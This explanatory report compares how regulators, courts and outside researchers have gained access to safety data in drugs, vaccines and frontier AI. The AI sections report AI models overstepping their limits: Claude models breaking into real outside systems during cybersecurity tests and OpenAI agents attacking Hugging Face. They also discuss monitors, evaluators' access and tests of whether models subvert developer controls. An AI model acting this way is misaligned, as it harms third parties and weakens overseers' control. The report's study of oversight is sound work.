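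The Public Citizen Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, asked the FDA for records on the artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The FDA withheld the records as trade secrets. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit defined a trade secret as a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make its products and that results from innovation or substantial effort. Reports of adverse reactions, such as eye inflammation, don't meet this definition because they don't describe how to make a lens.

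The court rejected the broad definition of a trade secret for two main reasons. First, the definition left nothing for the exemption's other category, commercial information, to cover. When the judges asked for an example of commercial information that wasn't a trade secret, the government's lawyer couldn't give one. Second, the definition came from private disputes, such as those over employees who leave with a firm's secrets, in which nobody has to weigh the public's interest in safety.

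The Department of Justice's guide *Exemption 4* calls the ruling a "distinct departure" from what courts had almost universally accepted. The FDA later put the narrow definition into its own rules (Code of Federal Regulations, *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential*, 2013). But state and federal trade secret laws still use broad definitions, according to Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018). The same toxicity study can therefore be a trade secret when a company sues for compensation but not when a journalist requests it from the FDA.

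The Health Research Group gained little from winning this point. The judges still let the FDA withhold most of the records as confidential commercial information, because the manufacturers had shown that rivals could benefit from them. The judges sent seven documents back for further review. They also specified that the harm used to justify withholding had to come from competitors using the information, and that embarrassment didn't count.

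The Supreme Court weakened even that limit in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), ruling that a company need not show substantial competitive harm to keep commercial information confidential. The information can qualify if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The FDA now publishes individual adverse event reports, but the narrow definition of a trade secret may not help an outsider obtain a company's unpublished safety study.

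### The European Medicines Agency's policies

EU law gives the public a general right to see documents held by EU institutions and agencies. An agency must refuse a request if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. For years the European Medicines Agency (EMA) relied on the commercial interests exception to withhold clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies submit when they seek approval for a drug.

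In 2007 two researchers at the Nordic Cochrane Centre asked EMA for the reports on two weight-loss drugs. EMA refused, and they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman found nothing commercially confidential in the documents. EMA released them in 2010 and late that year adopted a policy of releasing such reports on request. By 2013 it had released almost two million pages.

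Two American companies sued that year, AbbVie to stop the release of reports on its arthritis drug Humira and InterMune to stop the release of reports on its lung drug Esbriet. Their competitors UCB and Boehringer Ingelheim had requested the reports. A judge temporarily blocked disclosure in April 2013, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, set the judge's orders aside in November. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after EMA accepted some redactions, and InterMune's case also ended without a ruling on the main issue.

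EMA went further in October 2014 and adopted a policy of publishing clinical reports after deciding on a drug, without waiting for a request. Companies can propose redactions, but EMA decides. The first reports appeared in 2016. EMA suspended most publication in 2018 while it moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and began to resume it in 2023. Evidently, an agency can have the legal right to publish and still lack the staff to do it.

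In January 2020, the Court of Justice answered the main question, whether EMA should apply a general presumption of confidentiality to company reports. This would mean treating a whole report as secret without examining each part. PTC Therapeutics had sought the presumption to prevent the release of a trial report on Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease. MSD had done the same for toxicity studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Advocate General Gerard Hogan, an adviser to the court, had recommended this approach.

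The Court of Justice refused. EMA may examine a report piece by piece, and a company that objects must identify the sensitive passages and explain how releasing them would harm it. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, and a general fear that competitors will misuse the data is not enough. A company can still protect a manufacturing detail or a novel method if it meets this test.

### Competitors who use the data free

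The companies' strongest argument is that they may do less research if competitors can rely on their studies. When Monsanto's case went to trial, developing a pesticide typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and an average company tested 20,000 chemicals for every one it brought to market. A competitor that can get the same licence by citing the successful company's studies avoids most of that cost. The trial judge called this a "free ride at Monsanto's expense". The requests for AbbVie's and InterMune's reports show that rivals want such data.

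A legislature can address much of this by letting people read a study while preventing competitors from relying on it. The 1978 pesticide law gave companies ten years of exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients. From then until 15 years after submission, a rival could cite the data if it offered to pay. Scientists could read the health and safety results during both periods. Drug law has similar periods. In the EU, makers of generic drugs have generally had to wait eight years before relying on the original company's data. In the US, the wait is usually five years for a new chemical drug and 12 for a biological one.

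Sharing data also avoids repeating expensive tests. Congress expected data sharing to bring pesticides to buyers sooner. In medicine, it can spare patients the risks of an unnecessary repeat trial.

Exclusive use protects a company's data only where a regulator enforces it. A competitor could download a report in Europe and submit it in a country with no such protection. EMA's terms of use forbid this, and the pesticide law bars the EPA from giving data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent, but neither rule is easy to enforce. An exclusive period also doesn't stop a rival from learning which dose failed or how to design a better trial. Disclosure can therefore put the data's owner at a disadvantage, which the European approach of redacting specific passages only partly prevents.

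The argument is much weaker for reports of harm. If doctors read that an arthritis drug has caused liver failure, its maker may lose sales, but not because anyone has copied its research.

For AI, the argument is strongest for raw conversation logs, which a rival could use to train its own model. An exclusive-use period would do little to protect those logs, since no regulator routinely checks what a model was trained on. A rival could learn far less from the number of serious incidents per million conversations, so a developer would find it hard to argue that publishing that figure gives away its investment.

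## Disputes over who else may see the data

Competitors want companies' safety data, and doctors, academics and prosecutors have sought the data too, often because they suspected that the company or the regulator had missed a harm or kept quiet about it. Their access exposed problems, but some outsiders broke the rules on using the data. In the most recent dispute, data holders have reason to worry about the government.

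### Paroxetine and GSK's trial register

On 2 June 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, sued GSK over its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil). According to Fox News, he accused the company of running at least five studies in children and adolescents but releasing only one. The hidden studies allegedly indicated that the drug could lead to suicidal behaviour in children (CMAJ, 2004).

Spitzer could not enforce federal drug law, so he used a New York law against consumer fraud. He argued that a company deceives people if it promotes a drug based on one good trial while withholding others that contradict it. KFF Health News' *New York Attorney General Sues GlaxoSmithKline Over Alleged Concealment of Paxil Trials* cites a description of this approach to a drug company as novel.

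GSK called the charges unfounded. Reed Smith's *Food and Drug Journal* (2005), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the company had given the FDA the results of all its paediatric trials and had presented the available negative ones at medical conventions. If so, the FDA had the data, but doctors deciding whether to prescribe paroxetine to children probably did not.

The lawsuit quickly led GSK to disclose more trial data. The company posted the full results of its paediatric trials on 10 June and promised on 18 June to put trial data for all its medicines online (American Medical News, 2004). GSK settled for $2.5 million on 26 August, 12 weeks after Spitzer sued.

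The settlement gave GSK a legal deadline for keeping its promise. The company had to maintain a public register for ten years, with summaries of every trial it had sponsored since 27 December 2000, when a merger created the company. Older trials also had to be included if they were likely to affect a doctor's judgement, and GSK had until the end of 2005 to post the backlog (Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure*). The summaries had to report side effects, changes of method during a trial and early terminations.

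The terms of the Paxil settlement went beyond what the industry's trade association supported, according to Pink Sheet's *Paxil Settlement Requires Disclosure Of Early Phase Research*. British prosecutors investigated whether GSK had delayed telling the MHRA about the risks of paroxetine (Paxil) to under-18s, but dropped the case because the laws in force at the time were too weak.

### Rosiglitazone

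The register covered all of GSK's drugs, so a lawsuit about an antidepressant also led GSK to publish summaries of trials of its diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In May 2007 Steven Nissen, a cardiologist, and Kathy Wolski, a statistician, published an analysis that combined the register's summaries with FDA documents and published papers. Many of the trials had never appeared in a journal.

Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials with 27,847 patients and compared people taking rosiglitazone with people taking a placebo or another treatment. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 98%. The odds of dying from a cardiovascular cause were 64% higher, but the confidence interval for that estimate included the possibility of no increase.

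Pooling the patients from all the trials would have hidden the difference. There were 86 heart attacks among the 15,565 patients on rosiglitazone (0.55%) and 72 among the 12,282 others (0.59%). But the longest trial supplied 68 of these 158 heart attacks and had put twice as many patients on the comparison drugs as on rosiglitazone, which inflated the second rate. Nissen and Wolski therefore compared patients only with others in the same trial.

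For each trial, their method takes the number of heart attacks on rosiglitazone (*O*) and subtracts the number expected if the drug made no difference (*E*). It adds up these differences and divides by the sum of the variances (*V*), which measure how far chance alone could move each *O*:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(*O* − *E*) ÷ Σ*V*

Suppose a trial gives 200 patients rosiglitazone and 100 another drug, and three patients have heart attacks. *E* is then 2, and if all three were taking rosiglitazone, *O* − *E* is 1. If nobody in the trial has a heart attack, *O*, *E* and *V* are all zero and the trial doesn't affect the result.

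In July 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 20 to 3 that rosiglitazone raised the risk of heart problems, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. Three years later European regulators took the drug off the market and the FDA severely restricted it.

GSK and the FDA learned little from Nissen and Wolski's analysis. GSK had sent the agency its own pooled analysis in 2006, and *Rosiglitazone*, a 2009 reanalysis of the trials, notes that the company's and the FDA's results both supported Nissen and Wolski's. The register mattered because it let outsiders find the same pattern and publish it.

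Critics objected that most of the trials were short and that none had been designed to measure heart risk, so investigators may have recorded heart attacks inconsistently. Others objected to the method. *Rosiglitazone and Myocardial Infarction in Patients Previously Prescribed Metformin* cites research suggesting that leaving out trials with no events could have exaggerated the risk. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the increase in heart attacks was no longer significant with other statistical corrections.

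The data are hard to analyze by any method. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials presented to the FDA in 2010. No major cardiovascular events occurred in 15 of them, and in another 21 the events occurred in only one treatment group. In two-thirds of the trials, comparison patients were more likely to drop out. If investigators stopped following patients who dropped out, they would have counted fewer heart attacks in the comparison groups, which would make rosiglitazone look worse.

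European regulators had asked in 2000 for RECORD, a trial of 4,447 patients designed to settle the question. Its 2009 results showed more heart failure on rosiglitazone but no increase in heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths. At the FDA's request, the Duke Clinical Research Institute independently re-examined the data and confirmed the findings (*Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*). The FDA lifted most of its restrictions in 2013.

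The evidence does not clearly show that Nissen and Wolski raised a false alarm. When the 2009 reanalysis added RECORD's interim results to the earlier trials, the increase in cardiovascular deaths almost disappeared, but the odds of a heart attack were still 35% higher (interval 4% to 75%). The register contained totals for each trial but not the records needed to check whether a reported heart attack was real or when it happened. Nissen and Wolski could use these totals to raise a serious question in public, but answering it took a large trial and reviewers who could see that trial's records.

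### Oseltamivir

The dispute over oseltamivir (Tamiflu), Roche's flu drug, was about full clinical study reports, which can run to thousands of pages for one trial.

Governments had stockpiled oseltamivir for a pandemic, partly because they believed it prevented complications such as pneumonia. A 2006 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, supported this belief. It relied on an analysis of ten company-sponsored trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. When the Cochrane team began updating its review in 2009, it asked Roche for the data. Roche refused at first, then sent a selection of files. The team warned that its earlier finding might be unreliable.

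*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes the team's failed attempts to get the full reports from Roche. The EMA released parts of some reports in 2011 under its new disclosure policy. Roche supplied full reports in 2013, four years after the first request.

*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) reported the results. Oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3, and there was no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. It caused one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated. Treated adults reported less pneumonia, but none of the trials had defined pneumonia, and the difference was not significant in trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. Readers of the journal articles would have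 had little chance of discovering this.

Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites a later analysis, funded by Roche, that found the drug shortened symptoms by about a day in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu and had no effect in patients with other infections. The two results are compatible. If the drug shortens symptoms by 24 hours in people with flu and has no effect in anyone else, and 70% of the patients in a trial have flu, the average reduction is about 17 hours. The 24-hour figure measures the drug's effect on flu, but the 17-hour average is more useful to a doctor who prescribes without a test.

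The evidence on serious complications remains thin, even with every page available. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors* explains that most of the trials enrolled healthy adults and were too small to measure effects on hospital admissions or deaths. Governments spent billions of euros on the drug without knowing how weak the evidence was. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* repeats the charge that they wasted the money, but that goes too far, because a stockpile is a form of insurance and the trials did not rule out a benefit in severe flu.

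### The Vaccine Safety Datalink and outside researchers

GSK and Roche had an obvious reason to withhold unfavourable results about their own drugs. The health plans in the Vaccine Safety Datalink do not make vaccines, but, like Sentinel's insurers, they wanted to protect their patients' privacy and their own commercial secrets.

Until August 2002, outside researchers could use the data only if researchers at the CDC or the plans took them on as collaborators. Critics who believed that vaccines cause autism saw this as concealment. Dan Burton, a Republican congressman, threatened to subpoena the patient records. His Democratic colleague Henry Waxman warned that a subpoena could drive the plans out of the project and destroy it, according to NBC DFW.

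As a compromise, the CDC let outsiders submit proposals and analyse approved data in a supervised room in Maryland. In September 2002 one group proposed 13 new studies and 11 reanalyses. By October 2004 only one other researcher had applied, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Vaccine Safety Research, Data Access, and Public Trust* (2005).

The group's researchers, Mark Geier and his son David, first used the room in October 2003, 13 months after applying. Kaiser Permanente's Northern California plan complained that the Geiers had approval to study side effects of a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, but had compared autism rates in children exposed to different amounts of a vaccine preservative. It also accused them of trying to merge files in a way that could have identified patients, and to remove files from the centre. The Geiers denied this. Kaiser suspended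 their access. In 2006 they got approval for another study, which was also stopped, and government lawyers again blamed a breach of protocol. Lawyers for families who claimed vaccine injuries said the CDC had treated the Geiers unfairly.

The critics had some reasonable complaints about the CDC. In 1999 its researchers began studying whether the same preservative, thimerosal, was linked to developmental disorders. Critics said the agency told advocates in May 2000 that preliminary results showed no link, then a month later, at a meeting that included vaccine manufacturers, presented results showing a weak one (Institute of Medicine). Later research did not support a link with autism, but the selective release gave people a reason to distrust the agency.

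The CDC's "data sharing program" also gave outsiders less access than its name implied. The CDC had owned the data files for the years up to 2000, but a contract renegotiated in 2002 left later data with the plans. The Institute of Medicine could not establish why. Outsiders could not use the newer data for new studies, and for older years they got computer records that nobody had checked against patients' charts. To repeat a published study, they needed approval from the ethics board of every plan involved, so one refusal could prevent a full reanalysis. The institute doubted that confidentiality alone justified these limits, because the supervised room made a breach nearly impossible.

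In its 2005 report, the Institute of Medicine recommended giving outsiders earlier versions of a study's dataset, so that they could test whether choices such as whom to exclude had changed the result. It wanted the CDC to judge outsiders' proposals mainly on technical feasibility. It also proposed that a group of manufacturers, advocates and officials advise on the research plan. An independent committee would review outsiders' proposals, the CDC's own protocols and any changes to them, and the release of preliminary findings.

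The institute also warned that even one small breach of confidentiality could lead the plans to stop cooperating. The CDC (2005) replied that it shared the committee's principles.

### When the critics took office

In February 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became head of HHS, the US health department that oversees the CDC. He had long claimed that the Datalink held proof of vaccine injuries. HHS hired David Geier that year, and he began looking for evidence that officials had hidden a link between vaccines and autism, according to HealthDay (2025). Geier had kept publishing on the Datalink before he was hired. Jeffrey Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, found serious flaws in nine of the Geiers' papers from 2015 to 2017.

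Kennedy told the Senate in September 2025 that Geier was getting access to the Datalink, and complained of a seven-month wait. Kennedy said Geier was not conducting a study. The Senate Finance Committee's Democratic minority staff reported that HHS had published almost nothing about Geier's questions or methods. They also quoted Daniel Jernigan, who had just resigned as head of the CDC centre responsible for vaccine safety, as saying "we don't have the protocols".

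Without a protocol, nobody can tell how many analyses came before the published one. Repeated testing produces some false alarms by chance. An official who published only those could make any vaccine look dangerous without altering the records.

The effort grew in 2026. In February HHS and the CDC held a day-long meeting to plan new vaccine studies, according to a New York Times report reproduced by Protect Our Care, a campaign group. Kaiser Permanente was among the health systems represented, which suggests that the health plans were still taking part. Fierce Healthcare's *As public vaccine criticism quiets, RFK Jr. keeps safety inquiries running* names Martin Kulldorff, who helped to develop the sequential test used in vaccine monitoring, as the inquiry's leader. His expertise is a reason to expect better methods than Geier's. But Kennedy had said as a presidential candidate that he would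 produce enough science on vaccine injuries to hold those responsible to account in court, which is a poor starting point for an open inquiry.

Seitz and Tahir (2026), in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records*, report that HHS also sought identifiable patient data from the state networks through which hospitals exchange records. One proposal would have given HHS data from 90% of the population's medical records by 2028, according to a fuller copy of their article in POZ. Public health leaders questioned whether this was legal or useful, and HHS had not explained how it would protect the data.

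Richer records could help fill the gaps in Sentinel's insurance claims. But identifiable records collected in one place would lose the protection of staying with their holders, and a health plan could do little to stop an improper query by refusing it.

In October 2026 HHS announced a wider programme on vaccine injuries (HHS, 2026). According to *RFK Jr.'s Next Move*, a critical account by a vaccine scientist (Offit, 2026), the programme includes searching electronic health records for harms and paying doctors to report suspected injuries. Payment may reduce under-reporting, but it will also make new totals hard to compare with old ones, because reports could rise even if injuries do not.

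Officials can also misuse access by withholding reassuring results. CSPI, a consumer group, cites a New York Times report that FDA leaders blocked several studies of Covid-19 and shingles vaccines, including two that journals had already accepted. None had found an unexpected safety concern. Researchers cited by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia found unexplained pauses in 38 of 82 public CDC databases, and 33 of the 38 covered vaccination. In Scientific American's *A 'shadow CDC' is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*, an HHS spokesperson said that such changes were routine and not political, but did not address the vaccine data.

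The committee the Institute of Medicine proposed in 2005 would probably not have prevented this. It would only have advised the CDC's director, whom the administration fired in 2025. Kennedy also replaced all 17 members of the CDC's main vaccine advisory panel that year. A review body can restrain an overseer only if the overseer cannot dismiss its members or ignore its decisions.

### Comparing the routes

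| Route | Speed | Completeness | Privacy | Resistance to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | 12 weeks from suit to settlement for paroxetine | Whatever the settlement covers, for one company | Little risk if it yields summaries | Depends on a prosecutor choosing to sue, but the order then binds the company |
| Public register | Immediate once results are posted | Summaries of many trials, without individual records | Little risk | Strong for data already published, weaker for future updates |
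| Supervised data room | 13 months from proposal to first visit at the Datalink | Older, unchecked records | Strong | Weak if a government agency decides who enters |
| Independent custodian | Varies; Duke's check of RECORD took about three years | Potentially every record | Strong if only results leave | Strong only if the overseer cannot replace or bypass it |

An independent custodian here means a body, separate from both the company and the overseer, that holds the records or controls their use. Duke played a similar role for one trial. The Datalink's health plans partly fill this role, but they have their own commercial interests, and the veto that stopped the Geiers could also stop a competent critic.

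A lawsuit is fast partly because the company wants to end the bad publicity. The Cochrane team, which had no legal power over Roche, waited four years for data. But prosecutors sue over scandals that have already surfaced, and the paroxetine case helped with rosiglitazone only because the settlement covered all of GSK's drugs. A law requiring a register from the start would not depend on a scandal surfacing or on how many drugs a settlement happened to cover.

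A public register of summaries lets anyone raise a question, and a custodian can then let qualified people check the underlying records. Both need protection from the overseer as well as the company. One safeguard is to require everyone, including government analysts, to publish a protocol before seeing the data and to report every result afterwards. Another is to let several institutions keep copies of the public summaries, although copies cannot replace updates that an agency has stopped publishing.

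## What frontier AI developers record and who sees it

A developer that runs its own chatbot can count every message and holds the text of most of them, whereas a drug manufacturer has to estimate how many people took its tablets. No US federal law gives a regulator a standing right to inspect the developer's records, so outsiders mostly see them when the company agrees to share them or a court orders it to.

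### The records of a deployed model

Suppose a travel agency uses a booking agent that a software company built on a frontier model, and the agent cancels the wrong family's flights. The model developer has a record of the agent's instructions and its request to use a cancellation tool. The software company's log shows whether the tool carried out the request, and the travel agency has the stranded family's complaint. An investigator would need all three records to reconstruct the event, but the model developer may delete its record within a month.

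| Record | Usual holder | How long the holder keeps it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | The developer, for its own apps; otherwise the application maker too | Usually until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years at Anthropic if the user allows training | What happened to the user afterwards |
| Agent actions and tool calls | Split between developer, application maker and customer | Often 30 days at the developer; elsewhere the customer decides | Whether the action succeeded, and which requests belong to one task |
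| Safeguard alerts | The developer | At Anthropic, two years for a flagged conversation and seven for its risk score | Misuse that the software did not flag |
| Account enforcement | The developer | The developer decides | Banned users who return under another name |
| Usage counts | Whoever runs the model | Indefinitely, if they are only totals | The number of people behind the accounts |
| Complaints and ratings | The developer or application maker | Up to five years at Anthropic | Harms that users did not notice or report |
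| Logs of internal use | The developer | The developer decides | Activity outside the monitored systems |

The retention periods come from company policies of late 2025, and all have exceptions. Some business customers negotiate zero retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of a conversation once the model has replied. Others use the model through a cloud company such as Amazon, which has told customers of its Bedrock service that it does not pass their prompts to the model's developer.

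Models with published weights leave the largest gap. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI models while people use them, and finds that large providers already run the basic technology for 15. But the ratings apply only when a commercial provider runs the model, not to copies that people run themselves.

Even complete logs can mislead if the software that searches them fails, because an absence of alerts then looks the same as an absence of misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that flags dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks.

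The internal logs are also very large. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August its staff were assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when they found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing the data for METR had revealed a gap in Anthropic's own search before METR had read anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no further cases as serious.

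### How Clio summarises conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built that uses the company's own models to read users' conversations. No company could employ enough people to read them all, and most users would not want it to.

Suppose a woman asks Claude whether she can safely double the dose of her arthritis drug. Clio processes her conversation along with perhaps a million others.

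1. A model notes certain features of each conversation, such as its language and topic. It might reduce the woman's to "asks for advice on the dose of a medicine", leaving out her name and other private details.
2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups around shared centres.
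3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, such as "Advice on medicine doses", again without private information.
4. Clio arranges thousands of these groups under broader headings, such as "Health questions".
5. Analysts explore the result on a map. They can colour the groups by other features, such as how often Claude refused to help.

Clio has two more privacy safeguards. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, and a model removes groups whose summaries still contain private information. A check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final summaries. This result does not guarantee privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues say that formal mathematical guarantees are hard to apply to free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries.

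Clio is accurate enough to identify broad patterns. It put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right category, against 5% for random guessing. Running it on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Anthropic has used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which it could not have found by looking at any single conversation.

But the minimum group size that protects privacy can also hide rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, a kind of request that occurs less than once in 20,000 would then never appear as its own group. Analysing 100 million conversations would lower that cut-off to one in two million, though k-means might still put a rare problem into a larger group of ordinary requests. The larger analysis would cost about $49,000 at the published price,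 so cost is unlikely to be the main reason for not looking for rare harms.

### What the companies have published

OpenAI's main usage study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), used software to classify messages from more than a million conversations. By July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. The sample covered consumer accounts and left out users known to be under 18, people who had opted out of training, and deleted chats. These exclusions respect users' wishes, but a safety analyst would particularly want data on children, and people may well delete the conversations that troubled them.

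The original Clio study also left out business customers. Anthropic filled part of that gap in its Economic Index report of September 2025, which compared a million consumer conversations with a million transcripts from customers who connect their own software to Claude. In about 77% of the business transcripts, users gave Claude a whole task to complete, compared with about half of the consumer conversations. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company looked at nearly a million tool calls and judged 0.8% of the actions to be irreversible. It could not link a customer's separate requests into one task, so it would have missed a harmful sequence of steps that each looked harmless.

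Two other publications come closer to measuring harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. *Who's in Charge?*, published by Sharma and colleagues in January 2026, analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Users rated conversations with this kind of potential higher than average, so a system that relied on complaints would probably have missed the problem.

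Unlike spontaneous reports, both figures have a denominator, but they don't show what the chatbot caused, because many of those users would have been suicidal or deluded anyway. OpenAI also warned that small changes in its method could change the figures considerably. Outsiders can't test how much, because the company chose the definitions, drew the sample and kept the conversations private.

The companies also chose when to publish. OpenAI released its estimate together with results showing that a newer model handled such conversations better. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the competitive pressure to withhold such data.

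### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside evaluators mostly tested models shortly before release, a practice OpenAI dates to the launch of GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while the developer is still using it internally. Evaluators also learn little from such tests about whether the company's monitors work.

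Access widened in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "employee-like access" for a resident team. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

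Anthropic's arrangement began in October, when six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions, and it counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

METR's first results under these terms show the value and limits of its access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic let METR publish that conclusion. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October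 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see what METR concluded and that evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

An earlier review was done on more restrictive terms and was more critical. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions. The METR team's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but the team called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public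 version made the team think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and METR is too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). METR's published criticism is evidence against the claim that it is captive. The objection about access is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner.

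OpenAI's programme, announced in November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and their terms differ.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees tell them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and tests of its monitors | First phase covers one training run |
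| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models in training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff involved, decides on requests for more data and can ask for redactions. However, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

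Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right to explain its limits as essential. Apollo needs this right because of the rule on its conversations with OpenAI employees, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined, unless it can establish this independently.

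In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to give assessors deeper access over time. Mowshowitz seems right that the programme falls short of Altman's promise but is still welcome, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

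OpenAI's first assessments concern models in training and in internal use, and METR's published work at Anthropic concerns catastrophic risk. None of this work is designed to measure what happens to ordinary users, a larger gap that has had less attention. No outsider has the job of checking the estimate of 1.2 million people a week.

### Chat logs in court

The largest known transfer of user conversations to outsiders came from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces them.

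In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had erased. The order did not cover enterprise customers or those with zero retention, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November Wang ordered the company to hand over a random sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case, and proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant ones. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that the sample size, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access gave users enough protection.

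The sample was much larger than the one in OpenAI's own usage study, and the company could not refuse to provide it. A court has much more power to obtain data than an assessor working under a contract. But the publishers' lawyers and experts may use the logs only for the lawsuit. If one of them noticed a pattern of dangerous medical advice, the court's restrictions would make it hard to report it to a regulator or a journal.

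The preservation order also shows why retention matters, because a court can order a company to stop deleting records but cannot recover those already deleted.

### The EU's rule on researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving academics a general right of access. Article 40 lets approved researchers request non-public data from online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as "very large". The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

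A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually Ireland's for the big American companies. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and, unlike an assessor under contract, publish the results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative. The fine for refusing to comply can reach 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

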